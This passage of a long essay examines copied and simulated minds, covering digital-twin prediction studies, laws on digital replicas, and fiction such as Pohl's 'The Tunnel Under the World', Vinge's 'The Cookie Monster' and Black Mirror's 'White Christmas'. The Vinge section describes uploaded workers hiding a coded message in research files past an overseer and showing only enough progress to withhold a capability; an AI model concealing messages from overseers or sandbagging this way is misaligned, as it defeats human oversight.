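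The original headline figure of 85 percent was the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The researchers have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added comparisons that make the result easier to judge.

| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
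| Age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview simulations now score 87 percent by the original method, which divides their accuracy (69.4 percent) by people's consistency in repeating their own answers (79.5 percent). But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent by the same method. That baseline is about 20 points below people's own consistency, and a fairer measure is how much of this gap the simulations close. The interview alone closes half of it, and the interview and survey together close two thirds.

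The simulations need little interview data. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of the interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, and when they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, it fell by less than one point. The model evidently relied much more on facts about people than on how they talked. In games played for real money, no simulation of this kind predicted a person's choices better than the group average did. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

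Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and their originals was 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. The twins scored 74.8 percent on a measure of how close their answers came to the originals' answers, which is not comparable with the figures in the table. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 percent, and models given no information about the person scored 73.4 percent.

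The newer model may explain some of the difference between these results, but the questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked about things their data barely covered. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to put a twin to work, since workers have to deal with new problems. But a buyer may not care about a perfect likeness. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which concerns twins built from household survey data, accepts that every twin loses part of the person and aims only for one close enough to be useful.

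How convincing a simulated conversation is depends heavily on who is judging. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), researchers generated replies from one volunteer's private messages and mixed them with real ones. Five strangers chose the best simulated replies at least as often as the real replies, while seven people who knew the volunteer chose the real ones most often. The groups were tiny, but the result is to be expected, because a stranger can only judge whether a reply sounds human.

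*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could pass for the paper's lead author among people who knew him. The model had access to more than 434,000 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden partners and had to pick out the real one. They picked the system over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old, so a current one might well do better.

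The rules also made things easier for the machine. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask each other personal questions, such as what they got for their birthday. Personal questions would have spoiled the game, but they are what someone would ask to find out whether Nanette's copy was really Nanette.

Other people had written 61 percent of those messages, 2,949 of them in all. The researchers removed names and later destroyed the data. Commercial assistants can now also connect to private message archives. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the strongest public objection to one of these products was that the people at the other end of the conversations had never agreed to it, a complaint the wife in "A Kidnapping" could also have made.

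### Who may use a likeness

The real legal dispute is about digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of a person's face, voice or behavior. It doesn't depend on whether a replica has a mind. "Joan Is Awful" came out in June 2023, a month before American film and television actors went on strike, partly over digital replicas. One member of their union, SAG-AFTRA, told Deadline Hollywood that actors saw the episode as "a documentary of the future". The union accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios replied that they meant to use each scan only in the production that had hired the actor.

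The agreement that ended the strike in November 2023 sets different rules for a replica depending on how the studio makes it. If the actor takes part in a scan, the studio must give 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get consent. It must also pay for the scanning time and, if it uses the replica in that production, for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If the studio builds the replica from existing footage, it must get consent and negotiate a fee, which has no set minimum. Studios can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required number of live ones. An actor's consent remains valid after death unless the actor limited it.

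The agreement makes an exception for satire, docudrama and biography made from existing material, and Streamberry's lawyers would certainly have called *Joan Is Awful* a docudrama. The agreement also protects only actors, so it might have helped Hayek but not Joan.

Much of the American law on replicas is state law. Tennessee has protected everyone's voice as well as their name and likeness since July 2024. Under a California law in effect since January 2025, a contract term is unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the person would have done in person, is vague about how the replica will be used, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union negotiating for the person. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.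 The NO FAKES Act, a bill senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give every individual a federal right over replicas of their voice and appearance.

European law would have helped Joan more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent must ask for it in plain language and separately from other matters, so a clause deep in the terms and conditions would not be enough. The person can also withdraw consent at any time. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes, with a lighter duty for obvious fiction and satire, but disclosure doesn't let the person shown refuse. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed going further, with a right over one's own likeness that would last for 50 years after death. The GDPR stops applying when a person dies, so it would cover Martin in *Zendegi* while Nasim was scanning him but not once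 his son began talking to the copy.

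## Resetting a mind so that it never learns: from "The Tunnel Under the World" to "The Cookie Monster"

In many of these stories, owners rely on resets to get something useful out of a copied mind. A reset makes the copy forget every earlier attempt, which the owner still remembers.

The interrogation in *SOMA* shows how much that difference matters. The game takes place in a research station on the sea floor. The player's character and his companion Catherine, a scientist who is herself a copy, need a security cipher that a man named Brandon Wan knew. Wan is dead, but his brain scan is on file. According to The Escapist's *Keep continuity in SOMA to finish the Theta cipher puzzle*, the player loads the scan and needs one particular simulated environment and one extra module to trick him. Other combinations make Wan panic, and he then needs a reboot, according to TV Tropes, a wiki written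 by fans. The pair that works is a replica of the scanning room, where he expects to wake up, and a simulation of Alice, a woman he knows. By then Catherine has a good idea of what frightens him, but Wan thinks they have only just met. Once she has the cipher, she tells him that he is a simulation and shuts him down, which another TV Tropes contributor considers needlessly cruel.

Resets help an employer in much the same way they help an interrogator. A copy who refused an order yesterday doesn't remember refusing, and she has no complaints saved up. If she was sick of the job by evening, she looks forward to it again in the morning, like the instances in "Lena" that keep waking up cheerful. Resets give an experimenter a further advantage, which Frederik Pohl had worked out by 1955.

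### One day in Tylerton

In Pohl's "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt, who works in a chemical company's downtown office, wakes up screaming on June 15 from a dream of an explosion. His wife has had nearly the same dream. The rest of his day is slightly strange. His boss is out, a stranger at the cigar stand presses an unknown brand of cigarettes on him, and the elevator plays commercials for products he has never heard of. An acquaintance named Swanson stops him in the street, looks hopefully into his face, sighs and walks away. Around midnight, Burckhardt suddenly falls asleep.

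He wakes up screaming on June 15. This time a truck parks outside at six in the morning, plays a recording of fire engines, and blares insults at anyone who doesn't own a Feckle Freezer. A beautiful saleswoman, April Horn, takes him to lunch to apologize, and slips him the money so that he can appear to pay. He orders a $625 freezer and worries about telling his wife, who has ordered one too. That night a light switch shorts out, and he goes down to the cellar to change the fuse. When he moves an old trunk, he sees metal underneath. The cellar is a copper box covered with a thin layer of cement, and the boat he once built there is a fake, propped up on rough braces. He crawls under it for a closer look and suddenly falls asleep.

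When Burckhardt wakes, it should be June 16, but the newspaper on the steps is dated June 15. The switch works again, and he knows what is in the office mail before anyone opens it. Then Swanson telephones, and Burckhardt mentions that they met yesterday. Swanson is overjoyed. He has lived through the same day for weeks, hiding every night in a photographic darkroom that locks from the inside. Burckhardt used to hide there with him, until one night he got back five minutes too late and forgot everything.

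Swanson has found a tunnel under the town, and he and Burckhardt follow it for more than a mile to the chemical plant. In one room, people at television screens are dictating notes about shops and kitchens in Tylerton. In an office they find a progress report on a cigarette campaign, and Burckhardt understands that somebody is testing advertisements on the whole town, wiping out the day at midnight and trying different advertisements in the morning. They ambush Dorchin, the man in charge, and Burckhardt accidentally shoots April Horn. Her wound shows copper wire instead of blood, and she tells him that they are both robots.

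The explosion in his dream was real. The plant blew up and killed 21,000 people, and Dorchin copied their minds from their dead brains into robot bodies because, as April puts it, "the dead can't say no." April, who was nearly sixty and thought herself ugly, agreed to work in a robot body while her own sleeps somewhere. Dorchin doesn't erase his staff's memories, though she wishes he would.

Burckhardt threatens to go to the FBI, and Dorchin lets him walk out. Outside the door, Burckhardt finds a metal ledge, a chasm and a hundred blinding lights, and something the size of a mountain reaches a hand toward him. Tylerton is a miniature town on a table top, because Dorchin saw no reason to pay for a full-sized one. The story ends on June 15 again, with the truck outside broadcasting a call to vote for the Federal Party.

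### Why an advertiser would want the same day twice

Burckhardt compares the town to a colony of germs in a laboratory. A doctor who wants to test several versions of penicillin needs a separate colony for each, he says, while Dorchin can use one colony over and over. This also gives Dorchin a better comparison than an ordinary advertiser can get. An ordinary advertiser who shows one town two campaigns can't tell how much the first affected people's response to the second, and if he uses two towns, they may differ. Dorchin can show both campaigns to the same people, in the same mood, on the same morning, so any large difference in sales must come from the campaigns. His report gives an 80 percent chance that its forecasts will be within half a percent of the real result.

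Much advertising works by repetition, but people who forget everything at midnight can't remember a slogan from one day to the next. Tylerton would let him measure how people respond to a message the first time they hear it, but it would be almost useless for measuring how that response changes with repetition.

Burckhardt also estimates Dorchin's income. He supposes that a hundred companies each spend $20–30 million a year on advertising, or $2–3 billion in total. If better testing saves them a tenth of that, they save $200–300 million, and Dorchin might charge them 10 or 20 percent of the savings. Dorchin would then make between $20 million and $60 million a year, or roughly $950 to $2,900 per resident, which is more than the price of a Feckle Freezer even at the lower figure.

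A reset also makes punishment pointless. When Swanson begs Dorchin not to punish them, Dorchin sounds almost surprised and asks how he would do it. They would forget any pain by the next morning, so it would teach them nothing, and damaging them would cost him money.

The townspeople had already accepted the technology when it was used on others. Before the explosion, the plant ran on machines containing the copied minds of skilled workers. Pohl describes a petroleum chemist being strapped down and scanned, after which a dozen copies of him could run a plant day and night. Burckhardt's boss had assured him that the scanning didn't hurt the man. Burckhardt found the idea unpleasant and stayed away from the factory, but he kept doing the company's tax returns.

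### The copywriter's revenge

After the Second World War, Pohl wrote copy for a New York advertising agency, and he later sold books by mail for the publisher of *Popular Science*. Mail-order firms test their advertising by sending different versions of a letter to samples of their customers and counting the orders. They say that a letter "pulls" well or badly, and Dorchin's report on the cigarettes uses the same word. The version that pulled nearly twice as many new smokers as any other can't be used outside Tylerton, because many towns have laws against sound trucks.

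By 1955 advertising was a familiar target. Frederic Wakeman's novel *The Hucksters* was a bestseller in 1946. In 1952 the Supreme Court let the transit company in Washington, D.C., play radio programs with commercials on its streetcars and buses, where passengers couldn't switch them off. The elevator in Burckhardt's building also plays commercials to people who can't get away from them. Also in 1952, *Galaxy*, which later published "Tunnel", ran a serial by Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth that became their novel *The Space Merchants*. Its hero is a star copywriter in a future where corporations have taken over from governments, and his assignment is to make people want to move to Venus.

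The copywriter in *The Space Merchants* has to persuade people who can remember the last thing he sold them. Pohl removes the protection of memory in "Tunnel." April Horn expects Dorchin to keep going until he finds words that make people act, whatever the product, and the political broadcast at the end suggests that he has started.

### Editing a city that has to keep moving

Daniel F. Galouye moved the idea into a computer in *Simulacron-3* (1964), also published as *Counterfeit World*, and replaced advertising with opinion polls. As Yoke (2019) relates in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye*, Douglas Hall takes charge of a simulator whose artificial population will put human pollsters out of work. The company's owner wants Hall to reprogram it to present the owner as the ideal presidential candidate. Hall then finds that his own world is also a simulation, and that he is modeled on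 one of its operators in the world above. Most of the simulated people apparently have no human originals, so the novel belongs with the other stories about copied minds mainly because of Hall.

A real company was already selling simulations of public opinion, though it did not simulate minds. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, proposed to predict and manipulate human behavior by computer simulation, according to Penguin Random House's page for Jill Lepore's history *If Then*. Its simulated electorate consisted of 480 types of voter. It is unclear whether Galouye had heard of the company.

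The operators in the novel need to see opinions change over time, so they can't send everyone back to the same morning. Instead they edit the simulation as it runs. When a man vanishes in front of Hall, everyone else forgets that he existed. Secret notes by the simulator's dead inventor disappear too, according to a summary on Goodreads. Editing is harder than resetting, because a reset returns the town to a state that was already consistent, while an editor has to find every memory and record of the missing man. The operators fail to erase Hall's memory of the disappearance, or perhaps leave it intact on purpose, since the man he is modeled on has become a sadist.

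### What the owner loses

A reset also erases whatever the worker has learned, so a clerk who is repeatedly reset to Monday morning will keep making the same mistakes. Pohl avoids this problem by choosing work that requires ignorance, and Wan only has to supply a fact he knew before his scan. Most jobs are not like that, so an owner who wants an experienced worker needs some way to preserve what the worker learns.

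In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker named Case works with a recording of his dead teacher, McCoy Pauley, known as the Dixie Flatline, which his team has stolen from a media company. The recording is in read-only memory, which a computer can read but can't write to. After they talk, Case unplugs Dixie and plugs him in again, and Dixie no longer knows who Case is. Case solves this by connecting him to a separate memory bank, which lets him follow events from then on. This arrangement would suit an owner well, because Dixie's old skills stay safe in the recording and Case could discard the new memories whenever he liked.

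Case is also honest with Dixie, telling him almost at once that he is a recording. Dixie takes it calmly and agrees to help. In return he asks only that Case erase him when the job is over, though deletion is usually a threat in these stories. On the last page Case hears what may be Dixie's laugh somewhere in the network, so Dixie may never have been erased.

*Pantheon* (2022–2023) is about engineers, who are worth little without their experience. Scanning destroys the brain, but David Kim agrees to it because he is dying. His employer, Logorhythms, tells his widow that the scan failed and puts the copy to work. Kidnappers take Vinod Chanda, an engineer in India, to a scanner, and his copy wakes up in a simulated office with work to do.

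The series draws on short stories by Ken Liu. In one of them, "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", the company tries to run only the parts of the father's mind that it needs for engineering, but fails because his skill is too closely tied to his other memories. Enough of him comes back to send his daughter messages in emoji.

Some evidence suggests that a person can learn a skill without remembering the practice. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient, Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. A company might therefore be able to keep some of a mind's skills and delete the memory of acquiring them. But mirror drawing is a motor skill, and an engineer also needs to know things like why last month's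 design failed, which is much more like an ordinary memory.

### 1,237 first days

Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" appeared in *Analog* in October 2003 and won a Hugo Award the next year, according to Author Wars. It follows Dixie Mae Leigh on her first day in customer support at LotsaTech, the largest technology company in the world. Her best previous job was flipping burgers, and she is so determined to do well that she would gladly spend all afternoon on one customer's question about Norwegian vowels.

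Then an obscene email arrives. It mentions a childhood secret, a tree house that she burned down, and contains a clue to the number of another building on the campus. She goes there in a rage to find the sender, with a smug colleague named Victor. The people in each building turn out to believe it is a different date.

| Team | Length of one run | Date they think it is | Contact with the outside |
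|---|---|---|---|
| Exam graders | One day | June 15, 2012 | Telephone |
| Customer support | One week, mostly training | June 22, 2012 | None during the first week |
| Surveillance analysts | Three months | August 10, 2012 | No telephone, email or weekends off |
| Hardware researchers | One year | September 12, 2011 | A sealed laboratory and monthly messages to the boss |

One of the graders, Ellen Garcia, meets another Ellen Garcia among the analysts. The two Ellens and Dixie Mae work out that a professor named Gerry Reich has uploaded everyone who took his job test, and that he resets each team when its task is done. A team that runs longer has more time to notice something wrong, so it has to be isolated more strictly. The graders can safely have a telephone for a day. Two of Ellen's three calls reached only voicemail, and the friend who answered the other had taken the same test.

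Reich has also hired for a job that never gets past its first day. Victor has been telling Dixie Mae that the company chose the wrong people, because everyone in customer support is too clever or too restless to last the summer. That would be a foolish way to hire permanent staff, but these workers will never reach a second week, and Reich needs only their enthusiasm.

Reich can't treat his hardware researchers that way. Rob Lusk, a graduate student in his seventh and last permitted year, has to improve the computer that everybody is running on. If Reich only reset him, Rob would do the same year of research over and over. So Reich gives each new Rob the previous one's results and lets him believe that a team at Georgia Tech produced them. Rob is desperate because this team seems to be years ahead of him.

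The files that pass from one Rob to the next can also carry hidden messages. Rob and his colleague Danny find that one file of raw data is a disguised message, and that the key to it is in the header of Dixie Mae's email. The message is the cookie of the title, named after the small files that a website stores on visitors' computers to recognize them later. It is nearly a terabyte and contains a welcome to the 1,237th run of their lives. Dixie Mae mentions a speed-up of about a thousand. At that rate, a year of Rob's work takes Reich less than nine hours, and the previous 1,236 year-long runs took about fifteen months.

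The conspiracy began by accident. An earlier Rob and Danny, probably drunk, sent an obscene message to the company's help address, and it landed in Dixie Mae's queue. She got angry enough to go looking for them. Later Robs and Dannys improved the message from run to run. The insults now work so well because earlier versions of Dixie Mae supplied them. The copies have used resets to find out which insult works on her, much as operators in other stories use them to find out which lie works on a copy.

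Nobody escapes. Dixie Mae and one of the Ellens walk back to their buildings to be reset within the hour, and Victor, who was Reich's spy, has already deleted himself, believing he would return to his own body. The other Ellen will remember for two more months. Reich's next assignment for Rob includes a way to alter uploaded minds directly, which would let Reich keep them from noticing the mismatched dates. The conspirators therefore have to show him enough progress to satisfy him without giving him that ability.

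The two Ellens recognize their situation partly because they read science fiction. When they first suspect the truth, they list similar stories, including "The Tunnel Under the World". Acevedo in "Lena", by contrast, is valuable to his owners because he doesn't know how uploaded minds are treated.

### How information gets past a reset

Burckhardt escapes the memory wipe because the maintenance crews miss him. Pohl makes this believable by having the crews come through the tunnel every night and drain the robots one by one, so they can overlook one under a boat. A program that reloads a saved file resets everyone, so later writers needed other ways for characters to escape. Being missed is also much less useful than it seems. April Horn explains that anyone the crews overlook will either act strangely and get caught, or act normally and leave the test unaffected. To remember more than one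 day, a person needs somewhere to hide every midnight, and Swanson has a darkroom only because of his hobby.

Physical traces survive in Tylerton too. The copper cellar is there every day, and the air feels like October because Dorchin controls the date but apparently not the weather in his workshop. The residents don't have enough time to put these clues together. Oddly, Swanson never thinks to create a trace himself. He searches Burckhardt's face day after day for a sign of recognition, but a note in Burckhardt's own handwriting, hidden where only Burckhardt would look, might have convinced him the same morning.

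Pohl hints at a third way for information to survive a reset, inside the mind itself. After the last reset, Burckhardt dreams of shadowy figures that are not men, as well as the explosion, so the crews may have left some memories behind. This could happen if they drain memories from a robot's brain imperfectly, but not if the owner restores an exact file. One of Vinge's Ellens makes the same point when she says she expects no forebodings when she wakes up.

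Copies have their best chance when their work builds on earlier work, because the owner has to let some information survive each reset. Vinge's story still depends on several favorable conditions. Reich can read what his copies write but not what they think, so they can plot aloud as long as they don't take notes. He has to overlook a terabyte of hidden text in his own research files. The teams must also be able to walk from one building to another, which a more careful owner would have prevented by giving each team a separate world. Vinge accounts for this by making better separation between the projects one of the improvements that Reich wants from Rob. The first contact is still the least plausible step, but the copies have more than a thousand attempts, so it can be unlikely in any one of them.

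*Pantheon* relies less on luck. David needs access to computers to do his engineering work on a company's software, and he uses it to reach his daughter. Hall doesn't need to send a message, because a woman from the world above has fallen in love with him. She puts the operator's mind into Hall's dying simulated body and Hall's mind into the operator's real one. Hall is the only character in these stories who escapes by having someone else take his place.

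Wan has no such opportunity. He gives a single answer, to people who already know he is a copy, and no later run of him exists for anyone to warn.

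## Speeding up a copy's time to break its will

Matt Trent, the technician in "White Christmas", can set how fast a copy's time passes. To break one copy's will, he leaves her alone with nothing to do for months of her time while he waits a few seconds. The punishment depends on her remembering it, so it would be no use to Dorchin, because the people of Tylerton would forget it by morning.

The idea began as a comedy that Charlie Brooker had considered for some time, about a person who puts a mind into a toaster, which then falls in love with its owner. He then realized that this would be a nightmare for the toaster.

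### Three weeks, then six months

In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", Greta is in a clinic waiting for an operation, and rejects her breakfast because the toast is slightly too brown. An anesthetist tells her to count backward from ten. The viewer keeps hearing her thoughts as she seems to leave her body, and she panics when somebody carries her away from it. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, she is now a copy on a chip the size of a bean. People in the episode call such a copy a cookie, a term unrelated to the hidden message in Vinge's novella.

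Matt breaks the news to her at Greta's house. He gives her a virtual body and a white room that contains only a control panel, and explains that she will run the house. He tells her the buttons are mostly symbolic, because she already knows she is making toast. She insists that she is a real person and refuses to work.

Matt makes three weeks pass for the copy in seconds. She is badly shaken but still refuses, so he puts her through six months. This time she gives in at once. Reactor's review describes her as desperate for anything to do. The next morning Greta wakes to her favorite music and toast exactly as she likes it. According to TV Tropes, most customers apparently think a cookie only records their preferences, so Greta may not know that the one making her breakfast is conscious.

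Brooker cut a scene in which the copy watched Greta playing with her children and realized she would never hug them again. He thought it "too weird and nasty" for this episode, though he later used the idea in another.

Matt never resets the copy, because a reset would erase her fear along with her defiance. He therefore can't undo a mistake, and even a saved image would only let him start over. If he leaves a copy alone for too long, she goes permanently mad, and he can sell her only to video game companies as cannon fodder.

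Even when the treatment works, it may make the copy less useful to the buyer. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017) points out that Greta bought a copy because it is like her, but Greta has never spent months in solitary confinement. The copy will remember how brown the toast should be, but she no longer has Greta's moods, and she works only to avoid more solitary confinement.

### Five years in seventy minutes

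Matt tells this story to Joe Potter in a snowbound cabin, where Joe thinks they have worked together for five years. The story disgusts Joe, who doesn't know that he is a copy too. The police made him because the real Joe won't talk about two deaths, and they had spent two days trying to get a confession. Matt, who is under arrest for his own crimes, gets one from the copy in 70 minutes by being friendly and telling stories until Joe tells his own.

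Joe's five years pass in 70 minutes, an average speed-up of about 37,600 times, but nobody could hold a conversation at that speed. Unless Matt also has a copy in the simulation, he has to slow Joe down to normal speed whenever they talk. If they talk for an hour, the five years have to pass in the other ten minutes, at about 263,000 times normal speed.

The same limit explains why Matt leaves Greta's copy alone in an empty room. At such speeds, no person outside could argue with her, threaten her or keep her company. An operator could fill the time with recordings or another copy running equally fast, but leaving the room empty takes no work.

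### A thousand years a minute

After the confession, the officers leave Joe's copy running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute. He is alone in the cabin with "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday", the song that was playing when he killed a man. Whenever he smashes the radio, another appears and plays it louder. He experiences 1.44 million years each day, so two days last him about as long as the genus *Homo* has existed.

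| What happens to the copy | Subjective time | Time outside | Speed-up | Processor cycles per subjective millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta's first isolation | 3 weeks | 5 seconds (assumed) | 360,000 | 14 |
| Greta's second isolation | 6 months | 5 seconds (assumed) | 3.2 million | 1.6 |
| Joe's confession, on average | 5 years | 70 minutes | 37,600 | 133 |
| Joe's copy over Christmas | 1,000 years | 1 minute | 530 million | 0.01 |

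The last column is for a fast present-day processor, which runs five billion cycles a second. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so a model of a brain has to update at least that often. The speed used to get Joe's confession is much more plausible than his final setting, at which the computer would have to update his whole brain about a hundred times within a single cycle. Extra processors wouldn't help, because each update depends on the result of the previous one.

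Such numbers are hard to imagine. Most people can remember what they were doing six months ago, so they have some idea of what Greta's copy goes through. At Joe's setting, her six months of isolation would pass in about a thirtieth of a second, and all the time since the first farmers would pass in about twelve minutes. TV Tropes calculates that Joe would hear the song about 164 billion times in a day, but 16 billion would feel much the same to a viewer. The officers treat the setting lightly. If they forget to switch him off on the first day and do it on the second, he spends another 1.44 million years there.

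The scale also distorts any attempt to add up the suffering in the episode. To Joe, two days of punishment last as long as 36,000 eighty-year lifetimes. If suffering counts in proportion to subjective time, nothing else in "White Christmas" matters by comparison, but few viewers can have come away thinking that about the death of the little girl who freezes outside the cabin.

Joe's copy also probably would not remain mentally intact for most of that time. An instance in "Lena" develops dementia after about 38 subjective years, which would take 2.3 seconds at this setting. The longest-lived instance would have died in less than eight seconds. A faithful emulation of Joe would presumably wear out before the officers had left the room, unless someone had altered his brain to prevent it. Brooker took some of the ending from Stephen King's story "The Jaunt" (1981), in which teleportation is instantaneous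 for the body but lasts an eternity for anyone who stays awake. Those travelers come out insane or dead, which is probably more realistic than the episode's portrayal of Joe as still able to smash radios.

### What a subjective hour costs

An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. It also finishes in half the time. The cost of a subjective hour is therefore roughly

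C + M / s

where C is the cost of the computation in that hour, M is the cost of keeping the memory for an hour of outside time, and s is the speed-up. As s grows, the memory cost almost disappears, because the copy occupies the memory so briefly. The computation costs the same at any speed.

The three weeks and six months come to about 4,900 subjective hours. Someone has to pay to compute all of them, whether they take ten seconds or most of a year to run. The same computation could have run a willing assistant day and night for nearly seven months. The operators in "Lena" also face this expense, since fast-forwarding the cooperation protocol shortens the wait but still uses computing time. An owner who duplicates one broken copy can spread the cost over all the duplicates, but Greta's copy is useful only to Greta.

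Speeding up the copy's time saves Matt his own. At normal speed he would have to come back in three weeks and again six months later, and his customer, Greta, would have to do without the copy's work until then. But the speed-up requires an enormous amount of computing power for a few seconds. If the egg on Greta's counter provides it, she has bought a machine that can run a mind at three million times normal speed and will afterwards use it only for household tasks like controlling the heating. Renting the power during the visit would make more sense.

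In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to stay proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. The confession falls within that range. Greta's six months are somewhat above it if they pass in five seconds, but would fit if Matt waited sixteen seconds. Joe's punishment is hundreds of times too fast. Even if the rule still held at that speed, running the punishment for two days would use as much computation as running nearly three million household assistants for a year.

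### Why an empty room works

In an ordinary strike, the workers lose wages, the employer loses business, and each side hopes the other will tire first. Greta's copy can't put this pressure on Matt. He loses only a few seconds however long she holds out, and she knows he can speed up her time again. The isolation also makes the job more attractive to her. Running Greta's house is an insult after her old life, but it would give her something to do instead of spending another six months idle in the white room.

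Research on prisoners supports part of this. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared prisoners who had been in solitary confinement with prisoners who had not. The studies covered 382,440 prisoners, about 23 percent of whom had been in solitary. The review combined five of the studies, covering 4,517 people, to measure psychological symptoms in general. Isolated prisoners scored 0.45 standard deviations worse, which means the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two thirds of the others. They had more depression, anxiety, psychotic symptoms and hostility. In a study of more than 229,000 people, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to kill themselves within a year of release.

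Because these prisoners were not randomly assigned to solitary, and prisons tend to isolate people who are already ill, some of the difference in symptoms may have been there from the start. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that the odds of being sent to solitary as a punishment were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder. Still, several of the better studies allowed for earlier illness and found harm. The estimates vary widely. For self-harm, studies in the earlier review found between 1.6 and 6.9 times the risk, while Giguère and colleagues report odds about ten times as high in New York's jails. Of two studies that followed prisoners over several weeks, one found that isolated prisoners improved overall, while the other found that they stayed depressed and anxious as those in ordinary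 cells recovered.

The research gives much less support to the idea that isolation makes people obedient. According to Luigi and colleagues, studies have found that solitary confinement fails to reduce misconduct in prison and may increase it. On this evidence, Matt should expect a copy who is ill and angry. But she can end her isolation as soon as she agrees to work, whereas a prisoner usually has to serve a fixed number of days. She may well agree without becoming any more docile, which would leave Greta with an assistant who hates her and controls the locks and the oven.

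It isn't obvious how much of the harm would carry over to a copy without a body. Prisoners in solitary usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell, but they get meals, hear guards and can sleep. Greta's copy has none of this, and House of Geekery's *Black Mirrothon Part 7* (2018) notes that she doesn't even have sleep to mark the passage of time. Her first three weeks alone exceed the 15 days in a row that the United Nations' prison rules allow. But prisoners are also harmed by lack of exercise and poor medical care, which don't affect her. She also has no means of hurting herself, which protects Matt's investment but means she can't end her confinement by suicide, as some prisoners do.

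Sleep is the hardest part to make sense of. A faithful emulation of a human brain would need it, and the longest well-documented period that anyone has deliberately stayed awake is about eleven days. Six months without sleep would leave the copy unfit to sell. Either the copy sleeps and the episode doesn't show it, or the makers of cookies have found a way to remove the need. If they can do that, they could presumably remove boredom too, and nobody would need Matt to break the copy's will.

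### Does a faster mind suffer more?

All of this assumes that six subjective months are as bad for the copy as six ordinary months would be for Greta. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this assumption as a principle but didn't argue for it. Where the length of an experience matters in itself, they wrote, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They gave the example of an uploaded criminal sentenced to four years. A fast upload might serve thousands of subjective years if the sentence is measured in outside time, or be free in a couple of days if it is measured in subjective time.

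In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that no good account of subjective duration explains why it should matter to how bad a pain is. Merely believing that a pain lasted longer doesn't make the pain worse, so the experience itself has to differ, and he considers two ways it might.

People in accidents often report that time slowed down. One theory is that their thoughts speed up, so the outside world seems slow by comparison. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are moving quickly relative to outside events. The theory also fits Greta's copy badly, because nothing happens in the white room that could seem slow compared with her thoughts.

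According to the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. The best explanation Mogensen can find for why the number of frames should matter is that pain might come in short bursts with gaps between them, and a faster mind packs the bursts closer together. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. For Joe's punishment to be 530 million times as bad as the same time at normal speed, ordinary people would have to be unconscious for all but about one part in 530 million of their waking lives. Even then, the punishment would be worse only because pain filled more clock time.

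The strongest case for the principle is a thought experiment. Tiny probes record all the activity in the brain of a woman named Simone throughout her life. After her death, people run the recording as a simulation, sometimes over decades and sometimes in less than an hour. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast the simulation is running. It seems absurd that her life should be less good or bad because it ran on a faster computer.

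Mogensen replies that two experiences can match moment for moment and still differ in value. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and another that feels the same pain for two seconds. Every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with a moment of the longer one that feels the same, but the longer pain is surely worse. In a summary for a general audience, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he puts the chance that differences in subjective speed between animals matter morally at 10 to 30 percent. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70 percent.

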